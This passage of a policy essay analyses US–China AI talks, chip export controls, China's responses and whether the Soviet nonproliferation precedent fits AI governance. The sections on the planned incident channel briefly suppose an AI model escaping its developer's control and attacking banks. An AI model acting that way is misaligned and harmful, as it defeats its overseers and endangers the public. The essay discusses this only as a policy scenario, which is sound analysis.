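Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to start the Geneva talks. The White House described the talks as candid and constructive, and said American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegates had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

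Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment did not require either side to change any known practice, and it included no way to verify compliance.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards but signed nothing on AI. They agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Most of the summit's results concerned trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the leaders chartered a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that limiting the board to "non-sensitive goods" kept advanced chips,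 AI and export controls out of its bargaining. Heritage Foundation (2026) found that the summit produced no new export controls and no structural change in the relationship.

The Washington summit in September produced more. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements in a one-page statement. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the ministry also announced a planned memorandum on preventing military crises.

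Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would presumably qualify, but if a cyberattack used a Chinese model, Washington might consider it a reportable incident while Beijing might see it as an accusation. The 1963 hotline could work without such definitions because it only had to carry messages between leaders, but a duty to notify would require them.

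Chip controls did not delay the September agreement. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) concludes that this pushed disputes over technology restrictions and rare earths into the next round of negotiations.

In October the two governments were discussing whether the next summit could produce AI cooperation, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

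Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This agreement is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

China's account was vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes Xi calling for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor any complaint by Xi about chips, although it reports that he asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at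 Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua report describes what these might be.

Trump's opposition to global AI regulation also limited what the summit could produce. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two presidents as opposed on international rules. An AI regime would need at least some common rules, so in November the US was as much an obstacle as China.

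China did not mention chips in the Shenzhen account, although its foreign ministry had included the controls in its public report on the AI talks in Geneva. Beijing may have decided to discuss them elsewhere. It may also have preferred a friendly summit to another public argument. Xi had other priorities in November, including Taiwan and the trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce would expire on 10 January 2027.

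### China's case against the controls

Chinese officials argue that the controls politicise trade and damage an international division of labour that companies built by following the market. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called on the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Liu also warned that arbitrary disruption of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

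China has made a broader version of the argument at the United Nations. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 55 with 32 abstentions. The resolution expressed concern that developing countries still faced undue restrictions on importing technology for peaceful purposes. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

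The resolution echoes Article IV of the NPT, which many developing countries thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group was violating. China can appeal to governments that have the same grievance about AI, even if they don't object to limits on dangerous systems. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. If those countries came to see an AI regime as another suppliers' cartel, China would have to choose between defending the regime to them and leading the opposition to it.

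A standard American reply is that the chips are dual-use, so a promise of peaceful use gives little assurance when the Chinese government can direct a company to help its armed forces. This argument has some merit, but the controls also slow purely civilian work. Morrison Foerster says they aim to limit the computing power available for frontier models for both "military and civilian purposes". So a Chinese official who calls the controls an attempt to hold back the whole economy is exaggerating less than the American focus on military risk would suggest.

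China also uses export controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths in response to American tariffs, and the requirement cut supplies to the United States and other countries. That September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Ten days later China announced much wider rare earth controls. These would have applied to some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, and officials would have reviewed exports for making advanced chips case by case. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, the two sides agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the wider rare earth controls for a year.

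The Soviet Union never had a countermeasure this strong against COCOM. China's success in Busan gives it good reason to keep the threat available. The White House's statements after the May and September summits also mentioned rare earths, and American officials were still complaining in September that deliveries were too low.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would require companies to get permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. It would also exempt technology that its developers had already made public.

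The draft can be read as retaliation, but the ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. China would also need a licensing system for AI exports if it ever joined an AI regime, since the nuclear suppliers applied their trigger list through national export laws. The draft's exemption for public technology would be a serious gap in such a system. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who downloads them can use them without asking the developer or the Chinese government.

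### What Beijing links together

Chinese leaders have shown they will cut off security talks over unrelated disputes. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including military and climate talks.

In November 2023, China and the United States held their first consultation on arms control and nonproliferation in years. In July 2024, China suspended plans for another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and its foreign ministry said Washington was entirely responsible. A State Department spokesman replied that China was following Russia in claiming that arms control could not proceed while there were other problems in the relationship.

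Beijing withheld the kind of contact that Moscow had mostly kept separate from its quarrels with Washington. The suspension is therefore strong evidence against assuming that China will keep nonproliferation separate from other disputes. But four months later Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons and AI, so Beijing was still willing to endorse a general principle at a summit after cancelling a working-level meeting.

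In both cases the trigger was Taiwan rather than export controls. When Washington tightened its chip controls, China more often responded with economic measures, such as requiring licences for rare earth exports or pressing firms not to buy American chips. It went ahead with the Geneva meeting seven months after BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell its first slower chips to China, and with the Shenzhen summit days after the remote-access rule was announced.

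| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| August 2022: Pelosi visits Taiwan | Suspends or cancels military, climate and other talks |
| October 2023: stricter chip controls | Protests, but attends the Geneva AI talks in May 2024 |
| 2024: arms sales to Taiwan | Suspends arms control consultations |
| September 2025: wider Entity List rule | Announces wider rare earth controls |
| November 2026: rule on remote access to chips | Goes ahead with the Shenzhen summit |

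These cases suggest that China usually responds to economic restrictions with economic measures and suspends security talks only in disputes over Taiwan. If so, chip controls may threaten an AI agreement less than an arms sale to Taiwan would. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Beijing had other reasons to keep the 2026 summits friendly. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that in May China wanted to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Walking out of the AI talks would have made new tariffs and controls more likely.

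The separation between chip controls and AI talks could also weaken if the talks became more valuable to the United States. By threatening to stop discussing nonproliferation, the Soviet Union would have endangered something it also wanted badly. China would lose little by suspending a dialogue that has hardly begun, and the United States has already relaxed its control on the H20 chip in return for something it needed. If American officials came to depend on Chinese help with AI incidents, China might reasonably ask for chips in exchange.

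### Talks that cost neither side much

Since 2024, controls and talks have continued at the same time, which meets the weakest of the three meanings of coexistence. The record also gives some support to the stronger claim that the controls have not damaged the talks. The strongest evidence against that claim is China's protest in Geneva and the two years that passed before another official meeting on AI. But the change of administration in Washington may explain much of that delay, and the talks resumed while most of the controls were still in force.

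The US and China have agreed to talk about AI, to report some undefined incidents, and to keep humans involved in certain military decisions. None of these commitments limits which models a company may train or release, restricts what either country may export to third states, or allows anyone to check compliance, so there is not yet an AI regime for China to co-guarantee. The Shenzhen commitment has no published common text. By comparison, the Soviet Union had accepted common conditions on its nuclear exports before it attended its first suppliers' meeting.

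Chinese academics are more optimistic about the talks. Fudan University (2026) credits the May summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and considers the long-term prospects for cooperation good. They may be right, since early agreements between rivals are often modest. But the agreements so far have required so little of Beijing that it has had almost nothing to withhold in protest at the chip controls.

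China's willingness to keep AI talks separate from chip controls may face a harder test within weeks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Congress could pass the defence bill at about the same time. If the bill's chip provisions become law and China still helps to define what counts as an AI incident, that would be better evidence of this willingness than anything in 2026.

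## Does the Soviet precedent fit China and AI?

Washington and Beijing's agreements on AI limit very little so far, so they cannot show whether China would help to run a demanding regime while the United States withheld chips. Anyone who expects that it might has to rely largely on the Soviet precedent. The argument has four steps:

1. The United States and its allies denied the Soviet Union strategic technology while Moscow helped to write and enforce the nuclear regime.
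2. Moscow was willing to do this because it already had the bomb, the regime put no limit on its arsenal, neither superpower could safely attack the other, and both feared the same new nuclear states.
3. China is in a similar enough position in AI.
4. The United States could therefore deny China advanced chips while China acted as a co-guarantor of an AI regime.

The Soviet record shows that an embargo and cooperation can coexist, though some embargoed technology still reached the Soviet Union and Moscow kept inspectors out of its own plants until 1985. This refutes the idea that a state under embargo will never help guarantee an international regime, but a single case cannot show which conditions allowed the two to coexist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them note the same limitation.

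Two refusals offer a little evidence about what leads a government to cooperate on nuclear control. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, called the Baruch Plan. COCOM did not exist yet, so the embargo cannot explain the refusal. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* presents the episode as a warning for advocates of an AI pause, because the rival that was behind feared losing its chance to catch up. In 1968 China rejected the NPT, although it had tested a bomb four years earlier. Getting the bomb probably did a good deal to change the Soviet Union's mind, but China's refusal shows that having one was not enough to make a government cooperate.

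### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI in the first place. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected to proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the comparison fails:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.
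- No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones.
- Even one old bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

Most of this criticism is about whether nuclear institutions would work for AI. The argument from precedent is only that a rival under embargo would cooperate, which could be true even if AI inspections worked differently from nuclear ones. A stronger objection is that the value of AI is gradual. The NPT fixed the list of nuclear-weapon states by date, so Moscow could not lose its place however far its computers fell behind. A country that built the best AI model of 2026 and then stopped would soon have little standing in AI. China needs chips to keep improving its AI and remain a leading AI power.

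IAEA inspectors work with fixed quantities of concern, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, but Peace Research Center Prague (2024) points out that the equivalent for computing power would keep changing. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a threshold that covered a dangerous model today would have to fall to an eighth of its level within three years to keep covering equally capable models.

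Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and military use either. Governments negotiated that line, and most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. Exporters, for example, spent years deciding which equipment counted as nuclear for the trigger list.

According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model fits that description fairly well because it takes many thousands of chips. Running a downloaded copy takes far fewer, so the nuclear comparison fits the training of frontier models better than their spread after publication.

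### An embargo on the main ingredient

The Soviet Union did not need Western goods to remain a nuclear power, but China needs chips to remain an AI power, whether it buys them, makes them or rents them abroad. Tightening the controls therefore reduces what China can do in the same field that an AI regime would govern.

A defender of the precedent can answer that COCOM restricted nuclear goods too. It had an atomic energy list, and it controlled computers partly because weapons designers could use them. Moscow agreed to join the suppliers' talks while Washington was blocking a German reactor sale that Brezhnev wanted. This is good evidence that a state denied nuclear technology can still cooperate on nuclear rules, but the Soviet Union could do without the reactor and keep all its warheads.

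China's own chip industry provides a stronger reply. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. The paper estimates that Nvidia's total output, measured in computing power, is about 25 times Huawei's.

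They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. The controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier TSMC. To compensate, Huawei is making larger chips and designing them to calculate with shorter numbers, which takes less work. It also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 very tightly in a rack. Stacking layers of circuits would help a lot, but Huawei will not do that in its AI chips before 2030, and Nvidia reportedly will in 2028.

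China can make chips that the United States cannot take away, just as the Soviet Union could make plutonium. But the Soviet Union produced more than enough plutonium for its purposes, while Huawei makes far fewer chips than Chinese developers could use.

China is also better than the Soviet Union was at using the foreign technology it obtains. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that Chinese firms are absorbing banned technology and innovating with it, which Soviet industry rarely managed. Galeev and Sastry add that China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, while the Soviet Union attracted only a handful of American computer engineers during the Cold War. They do see one similarity to the Soviet Union, in that Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled chips inefficiently.

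Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a highly competitive model cheaply through better memory management and synthetic data (training material generated by AI). But it accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have.

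The Soviet precedent fits better if the people who doubt that chips are a chokepoint are right. If China can build strong models with few chips, the chip controls resemble COCOM's embargo on computers, which hurt Moscow but did not threaten its nuclear status. But an AI regime that relied on counting chips would then be weak too. If chips are decisive, counting them is a good way to enforce the regime, but the embargo takes away the capability that would make China worth having as a partner. The precedent is most helpful if chips matter enough for inspectors to learn something by counting them, but not so much that a country short of them can no longer build leading models.

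### How far behind China is

Current measures suggest something like this is true. China's best models are only a few months behind America's, although China has far less computing power.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made a similar comparison for hacking ability, where the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

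In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates the American lead in both models and computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate its power supply from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. They then worked out how many chips that power could run and compared the data centre with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

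| Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking ability, closed against open-weight models | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Leading developers, November 2026 | 6–9 months | Freedom Frequency |
| Total computing power | 7 to 9 times | Freedom Frequency; Parrack |
| AI chips made in 2026, by total performance | 25 times (Nvidia against Huawei) | Somala and Bye |
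| Large data centres | 14 times (Colossus 2 against Horinger) | Cottier and Bye |

The 93-day gap may understate China's lag, because American companies could have reached the same score earlier with models they had not released. A general index can also hide weaknesses in the abilities that matter most to an AI regime. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In one of the tests, models had to turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

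Open models may be catching up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a lead of about 4.4 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends like these seldom hold for long, and some open models are American, so this is weak evidence about China, but it does count against assuming that a chip shortage must widen the quality gap.

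Chinese developers also use many chips they do not own, so ownership figures understate the computing power available to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely this year at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s. Chips from Huawei, China's main chip designer, perform at about half to three-quarters of an H100, so its 1.5 million chips equal roughly 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s. China therefore rents about as much computing power abroad as Huawei adds in a year. Washington's November rule on remote access threatens a large part of this rented computing power.

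The Soviet Union helped write the NPT while it was still well behind the United States in missiles, so the treaty did not depend on parity, though it may have depended on mutual vulnerability. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each could devastate the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

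The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that they would remain so even after someone built artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people across most mental tasks. If he is right, China could accept a lag in AI without fearing for its survival, much as the Soviet Union accepted a lag in computers.

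However, additional chips remain useful in a way that additional missiles do not. Once each superpower could destroy the other, another hundred missiles changed little. Parrack argues that extra computing power provides more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Each chip also becomes more valuable as AI improves. China therefore has more reason to worry about having a seventh or a ninth as much computing power as the United States than Moscow had to worry about having fewer missiles.

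### Whether a limit would lock in China's lag

The NPT put no cap on Soviet weapons, so it did not test whether Moscow would limit itself. A Quincy Institute brief on nuclear cooperation treats limits on the superpowers' own arsenals and rules that encourage other states to forgo nuclear weapons as separate types of cooperation. An AI regime that covered the leading powers' own developers would combine the two, and China might conclude that by joining it would lose its chance to catch up. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

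China's choice depends on three quantities:

- **G**, the gain from the restraint that other countries, including the United States, accept because China joins;
- **C**, the cost to China of obeying the limits itself;
- **D**, any extra loss that the chip controls cause because China has joined.

Joining pays if G > C + D.

The chip controls hurt China whether or not it joins the agreement, so their total harm does not affect its decision. They count against joining only if membership makes them hurt more. That could happen if the agreement's rules blocked ways of coping with the shortage, such as smuggling chips, building many inferior ones, or finding training methods that need fewer.

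The numbers in the next table are invented and only show how the choice can change with the type of agreement.

| Agreement | G | C | D | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: the NPT | 8 | 1 | 0 | +7 |
| China: no release or export of dangerous models | 5 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| China: the same ceiling on every country's models | 8 | 3 | 2 | +3 |
| China: a freeze on every country's computing power | 8 | 3 | 7 | −2 |

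Suppose the chip controls are a loss of 20 for China on the same scale. China is then at −20 with no agreement, −17 with a common ceiling, and −22 with a freeze. It would join the ceiling, even though the embargo is by far its largest loss, but not the freeze. To make a freeze worth joining, the United States would have to bring D below 5, perhaps by relaxing the controls, or offer China something more.

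A freeze does so badly because it would preserve a gap that the chip controls helped to create. If both countries had to stop adding computing power today, the United States would still have seven to nine times as much as China, and Chinese companies could no longer narrow the gap by making more chips.

A common ceiling has a different effect. Suppose an agreement allows models up to level 100, the best American model is at 90 and the best Chinese one at 30, and both double every year. American developers reach the ceiling in about 2 months and have to stop. Chinese developers reach it in about 21 months, and from then on the two countries' best models are equal. If a shortage of chips slows Chinese progress to one doubling every 18 months, Chinese developers reach the ceiling in about 31 months. The extra ten months should not be counted in D, since the shortage would have slowed China without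 the agreement too.

A ceiling would still put China at a further disadvantage, however. China has partly made up for scarce chips with clever methods, and a ceiling would stop it from using them to overtake the United States. If the two countries' models were equally good, the one with more chips could also run more copies. Parrack therefore argues that the United States can "pace" AI, or deliberately slow its progress, without losing its real advantage, which is its quantity of computing power rather than a few months of research. That argument could make officials in Beijing suspicious. Parrack also considers what would happen if the United States slowed down and its export controls then failed, so supporting a ceiling might make Washington more reluctant to relax the controls.

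The inequality leaves out two possibilities. First, Beijing might expect the United States to accept limits even if China did not, in which case China would do better to stay outside the agreement and benefit from American restraint. That seems unlikely, given how often American opponents of regulation cite competition with China. Second, Beijing may care more about its position relative to the United States than about its own gains. In that case, an agreement that helped both countries equally would have no value to it. Soviet leaders also worried about relative position, but keeping the bomb from West Germany helped Moscow more directly than it helped Washington.

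### Looking for another West Germany

Both superpowers could name the countries they worried would get nuclear weapons. In the NPT talks, Moscow badly wanted West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons, and Washington could help secure that promise because West Germany depended on American protection. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by US Defense Secretary McNamara of eight states that might get nuclear weapons by 1973, including Germany, Japan, India and Israel.

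No country has that role in AI today. Washington and Beijing each worry most about the other's developers. American allies make the best chips and the machines for producing them, but none has a developer whose models seem to frighten Beijing as the prospect of a German bomb frightened Moscow. India, Japan or a Gulf state might one day become a serious competitor, but that would not necessarily make it a danger to both leading powers.

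The best substitute is a fear of small groups. Fearon thinks advanced AI could "democratize" weapons of mass destruction by enabling many more people to make them. China and the United States would both be targets. But AI Frontiers considers it uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people this ability. Even if it does, a terrorist group cannot sign a treaty, and no patron can promise to control it. Washington and Beijing would instead have to restrain the companies that supply the models, including their own.

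For China, that means publishing model weights, as Moonshot did with all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests a practical motive, which is that customers run the downloaded model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's computing power would allow. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) adds that cheap open models could make it difficult for American companies to justify their prices.

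A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers has more reason to give its weights away, which a regime against the spread of dangerous models would try to prevent. This is the clearest way chip controls could damage an AI regime, and it is why D is 2 in the table for an agreement on releases and exports. The COCOM embargo on Western computers did not give Moscow a similar reason to hand out nuclear technology.

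China resembles France in 1974 more than the Soviet Union in having exports to lose. France joined the nuclear suppliers only on terms that protected its existing contracts and let it block decisions, and China would probably ask for similar terms.

Nuclear suppliers could also correct some of their mistakes by stopping fuel deliveries or asking for spent fuel back, but a developer cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Hatz notes that some supporters of chip controls concede that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine limits on hardware.

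The shared interest may grow as open models improve. If open models trail the leading American companies' models by only six or seven months in hacking, criminals anywhere will soon have the same capabilities, and they can attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. In July, Kimi K3 was still so far behind at hacking that Beijing had less to fear from its release. But open models will also become more commercially valuable as they improve, which strengthens the case against restraint.

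The United States could not fairly present open-weight models as a Chinese problem. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, and that a major American developer had resumed publishing weights. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A joint rule on open weights would therefore restrict companies in both countries, and Chinese companies would probably lose more.

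Even a shared fear might not make China a good co-guarantor. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Russia, a member of COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, obstructed updates to the control lists as its relations with the West worsened. Russia also kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places and used the members' exchanges of information to gather intelligence. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a hostile member can do a good deal of harm while staying in the group.

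### Dependence in both directions

The Soviet Union had no leverage comparable to China's over rare earths. Galeev and Sastry note that Soviet computers rarely sold even in Eastern Europe, so no foreign industry depended on them, whereas China has large export markets and an important place in the semiconductor supply chain.

This could endanger cooperation on AI. Washington has already traded chips for magnets, and if it also traded them for help with an AI regime, chip controls and AI cooperation would no longer be separate policies. A dispute over chips could also escalate. If China cut off rare earths and American factories closed, officials from the two countries probably wouldn't share information about AI incidents soon afterward.

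But China's leverage may also protect the AI talks. A government that wants to retaliate for economic restrictions can impose economic measures of its own or withdraw from security cooperation. Moscow had few economic measures available and still kept up its work on nonproliferation. Beijing has effective ones, so it has less need to retaliate by withdrawing from AI cooperation. That may help explain why it has mostly answered chip controls with economic measures.

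Mutual dependence also gives Washington and Beijing a reason to avoid a complete break. Washington and Moscow had such a reason mainly because of nuclear weapons. This dependence may help preserve the relationship more than it helps an AI regime. A government that needs rare earths could decide to overlook a Chinese violation, which would keep the talks going but weaken the rules. The United States similarly went easier on Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s.

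The two countries' dependence on each other is also unlikely to last as long as a good agreement should. The NPT, for example, has been in force for more than fifty years. China is trying to replace American chips and the United States is trying to replace Chinese rare earths, and each will be freer to put pressure on the other once it succeeds. For now, dependence probably helps cooperation more than it hurts, because each side can respond to an economic attack without disrupting the AI talks. That could change if one of them found substitutes several years before the other.

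## Which AI agreements could stand alongside chip controls

Whether the United States and China can agree on AI while the chip controls last depends partly on what the agreement would require them to transfer to each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union needed no COCOM exceptions when each restrained its own conduct, but their joint projects often needed special permission. AI agreements range from a warning channel, which mainly carries messages, to shared computing power, which the controls withhold.

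| Agreement | What would cross the line | Permission needed | Likely breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings and some technical detail | None for most messages | One side stays silent or mistrusts a warning |
| Common rules on exports and releases | No controlled technology | None | Open-weight models |
| Joint limits with verification | Inspectors, monitoring equipment, perhaps chips | Licences and access to data centres | Hidden computing power |
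| Joint research or shared computing | Test methods, access to models, computing power | Licences for restricted models and chips | Research that also makes models more capable |

### Warnings about incidents

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the planned US–China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A message that a model has escaped its developer's control and is attacking banks contains no controlled technology. A useful warning might also have to identify the software flaw the model is exploiting, but the sender could explain how to repair it without giving a rival a working attack.

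The channel is more likely to fail because sending a warning means admitting a problem. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company had lost control of a model, Washington could use the report as grounds for new restrictions on that company. American officials could promise not to do so, but they could not bind Congress.

A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before the first emergency. That seems right, since officials who already know each other are less likely to mistake a warning for a trick.

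### Rules for exports and releases

Under common export rules, each government would restrict its own companies through its own licensing law, as the nuclear suppliers did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and officials would track resales and check that owners had really scrapped old chips. The proposal's main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

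Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States could encourage China to protect its own chips in the same way, much as it helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. China could do this whether or not it was allowed to buy American chips. It would lose few sales for now, because Huawei cannot yet meet domestic demand.

They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The two governments would first have to agree on how to recognise such a model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the governments can discuss how to organise tests, but should not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. Each side could test its own models against a common standard and keep the questions secret, but the other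 side would then have to trust the results.

Chip controls cannot replace China's consent to such a ban. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that Beijing would see American pressure against open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its companies. The Trump administration's own AI plan encourages open models. A ban limited to a few measurable dangers and applied equally to both countries would therefore have a better chance than a general rule against open weights.

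### Limits on frontier development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council, which takes decisions by consensus. The main rules are:

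- no country may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations;
- inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any training run above 10²² calculations in writing, at the data centre;
- within 120 days, countries must place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility;
- countries must restrict research that would make training much more efficient.

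The ceiling is low enough that both countries would have to stop training models the size of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train in 2024.

The draft would largely end the American chip embargo once China joined. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, with tracking, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus even between members. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips stay useful for only a few years, while a country could use the equipment to keep making chips long after leaving the agreement. They cite COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as precedents for these trade rules.

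The United States could therefore still use its veto to keep advanced lithography machines from China. But China would have the same veto and could block the sale of a Dutch machine to an American factory. Washington would probably demand an exemption for its allies' trade, and Beijing would then have little reason to accept a veto that worked only against China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats China as a rival to be deterred rather than a partner that would help run a regime. It predicts that the great powers will restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one of them lasting dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government could use the threat to demand inspections. The paper also opposes selling advanced chips to adversaries, so its plan would keep the embargo in place.

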